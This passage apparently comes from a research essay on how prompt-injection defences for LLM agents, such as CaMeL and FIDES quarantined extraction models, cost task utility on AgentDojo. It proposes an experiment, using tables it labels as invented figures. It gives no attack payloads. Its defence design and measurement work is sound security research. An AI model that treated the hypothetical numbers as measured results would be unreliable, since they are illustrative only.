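Clustering also makes retries less useful. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injection, in agents without a quarantined model. Between 47% and 77% of first steps failed, and retries kept failing in the same way until they ran out.

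The formula also allows a rough check on the FIDES results. Suppose each of the 71 AgentDojo tasks that need reading took two extraction calls, and undefended GPT-4o's success rate of about 82% also held for those tasks. About 19% of calls would then have to ruin a task for extraction failures alone to produce the weighted gap of 20.8 points. That rate seems too high for short questions about texts that GPT-4o handled well as an undefended agent. It would be more plausible if many of the planner's questions were unclear.

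### An experiment that would measure the share

A researcher could measure the share directly by running the same tasks in several versions of one agent. Only the treatment of the quarantined model's replies would change, and policy checks would stay off. These results are invented to show the calculation:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed out of 100 (hypothetical) | Share of the gap recovered |
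|---|---|---|
| Plain output, with the schema only in the prompt | 62 | 0% |
| Constrained decoding | 65 | 15% |
| Retries after a schema violation | 66 | 20% |
| Constrained decoding and retries | 67 | 25% |
| Perfect quarantined model | 72 | 50% |
| No defence | 82 | 100% |

The gap is 20 points (82 − 62). Constrained decoding alone recovers three points and retries alone recover four, but together they recover only five because either one would have rescued the same two tasks. A perfect quarantined model recovers another five by avoiding wrong values and false abstentions. The remaining ten points come from planning mistakes and other effects of hiding the data.

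A person can stand in for a perfect quarantined model. For each extraction call, they would receive only the question, text and schema that the planner supplied, and return the right value or report that they could not. The call would still fail if the schema ruled out the right answer. Repeating the test with questions and schemas written by a person would show how much of the utility loss comes from faults in the planner's versions. At 4.9 tool calls per program, the 97 AgentDojo tasks contain fewer than 500 extraction calls, so the work would take days.

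CaMeL suits this experiment better than FIDES because the researcher can save each program and rerun it with a different quarantined model, so any consistent change in the result must come from that model's replies. A FIDES planner may choose different steps after seeing a different reply, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the replies from the effect of the planner's choices. However, the published FIDES runs without constrained decoding already provide a plain-output score. The GitLab test of Untrusted Content Masking made a similar comparison for one cause and found that allowing strings recovered the lost tasks.

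The researcher also needs a record of every question, schema, raw reply and validation error. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which tested defences for agents with long-term memory, found a difference between two sets of results that either a change of model or discarded extraction output could have caused. Without a log of that output, the paper could not separate the two causes. Elsewhere in the same project, some calls went to the wrong model without raising an error, so the log should also include which model answered each call.

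One run of 97 tasks would not be enough to measure small effects. Suppose constrained decoding fixes five tasks and breaks two others, for a net gain of three. If it had no real effect, each of those seven changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. Distinguishing a three-point gain from chance would take repeated runs and more tasks.

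### Why the shares can overlap

Many failed tasks have more than one cause, so giving each a single label and counting the labels would oversimplify. *APEX* (2026) counts the causes of 813 failed tasks from 5,486 attack cases, in tests of a defence that checks actions just before an agent carries them out. A blocked action can fall into more than one category, so the totals cannot simply be added. In 597 of the failures, the defence had not blocked anything the task required. Most of the failures would probably have happened without the defence too, so they do not belong in a utility gap.

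The same difficulty affects the hypothetical experiment. Its 20 lost tasks might divide up like this:

| What would rescue the task | Tasks (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Only a perfect quarantined model | 4 |
| Only a better planner | 7 |
| Either one | 6 |
| Both together, but neither alone | 3 |

A task might fail because the quarantined model returns an invalid date and the program has no fallback. Either a correct date or a branch that looks up the date in the user's calendar would fix it. Another task might need both better extraction and a better plan, because the planner chooses the wrong email and the quarantined model would misread the right one.

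The perfect quarantined model alone recovers 4 + 6 = 10 tasks, or 50% of the gap, and the better planner alone recovers 7 + 6 = 13, or 65%. The shares add up to 115% because both include the six tasks that either one could recover.

Extraction's share of the gap also depends on which model improves first. If the planner improves first, a perfect quarantined model can recover only the seven remaining tasks. Extraction therefore accounts for 35% to 50% of the original gap, and researchers should report that range instead of a single number.

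With the better planner, extraction failures would explain all of the remaining gap, even though they would make the agent fail seven tasks instead of ten. A share measured with GPT-4o as the planner may therefore be far too low for an agent with a newer planner, even if that agent's quarantined model makes fewer mistakes.
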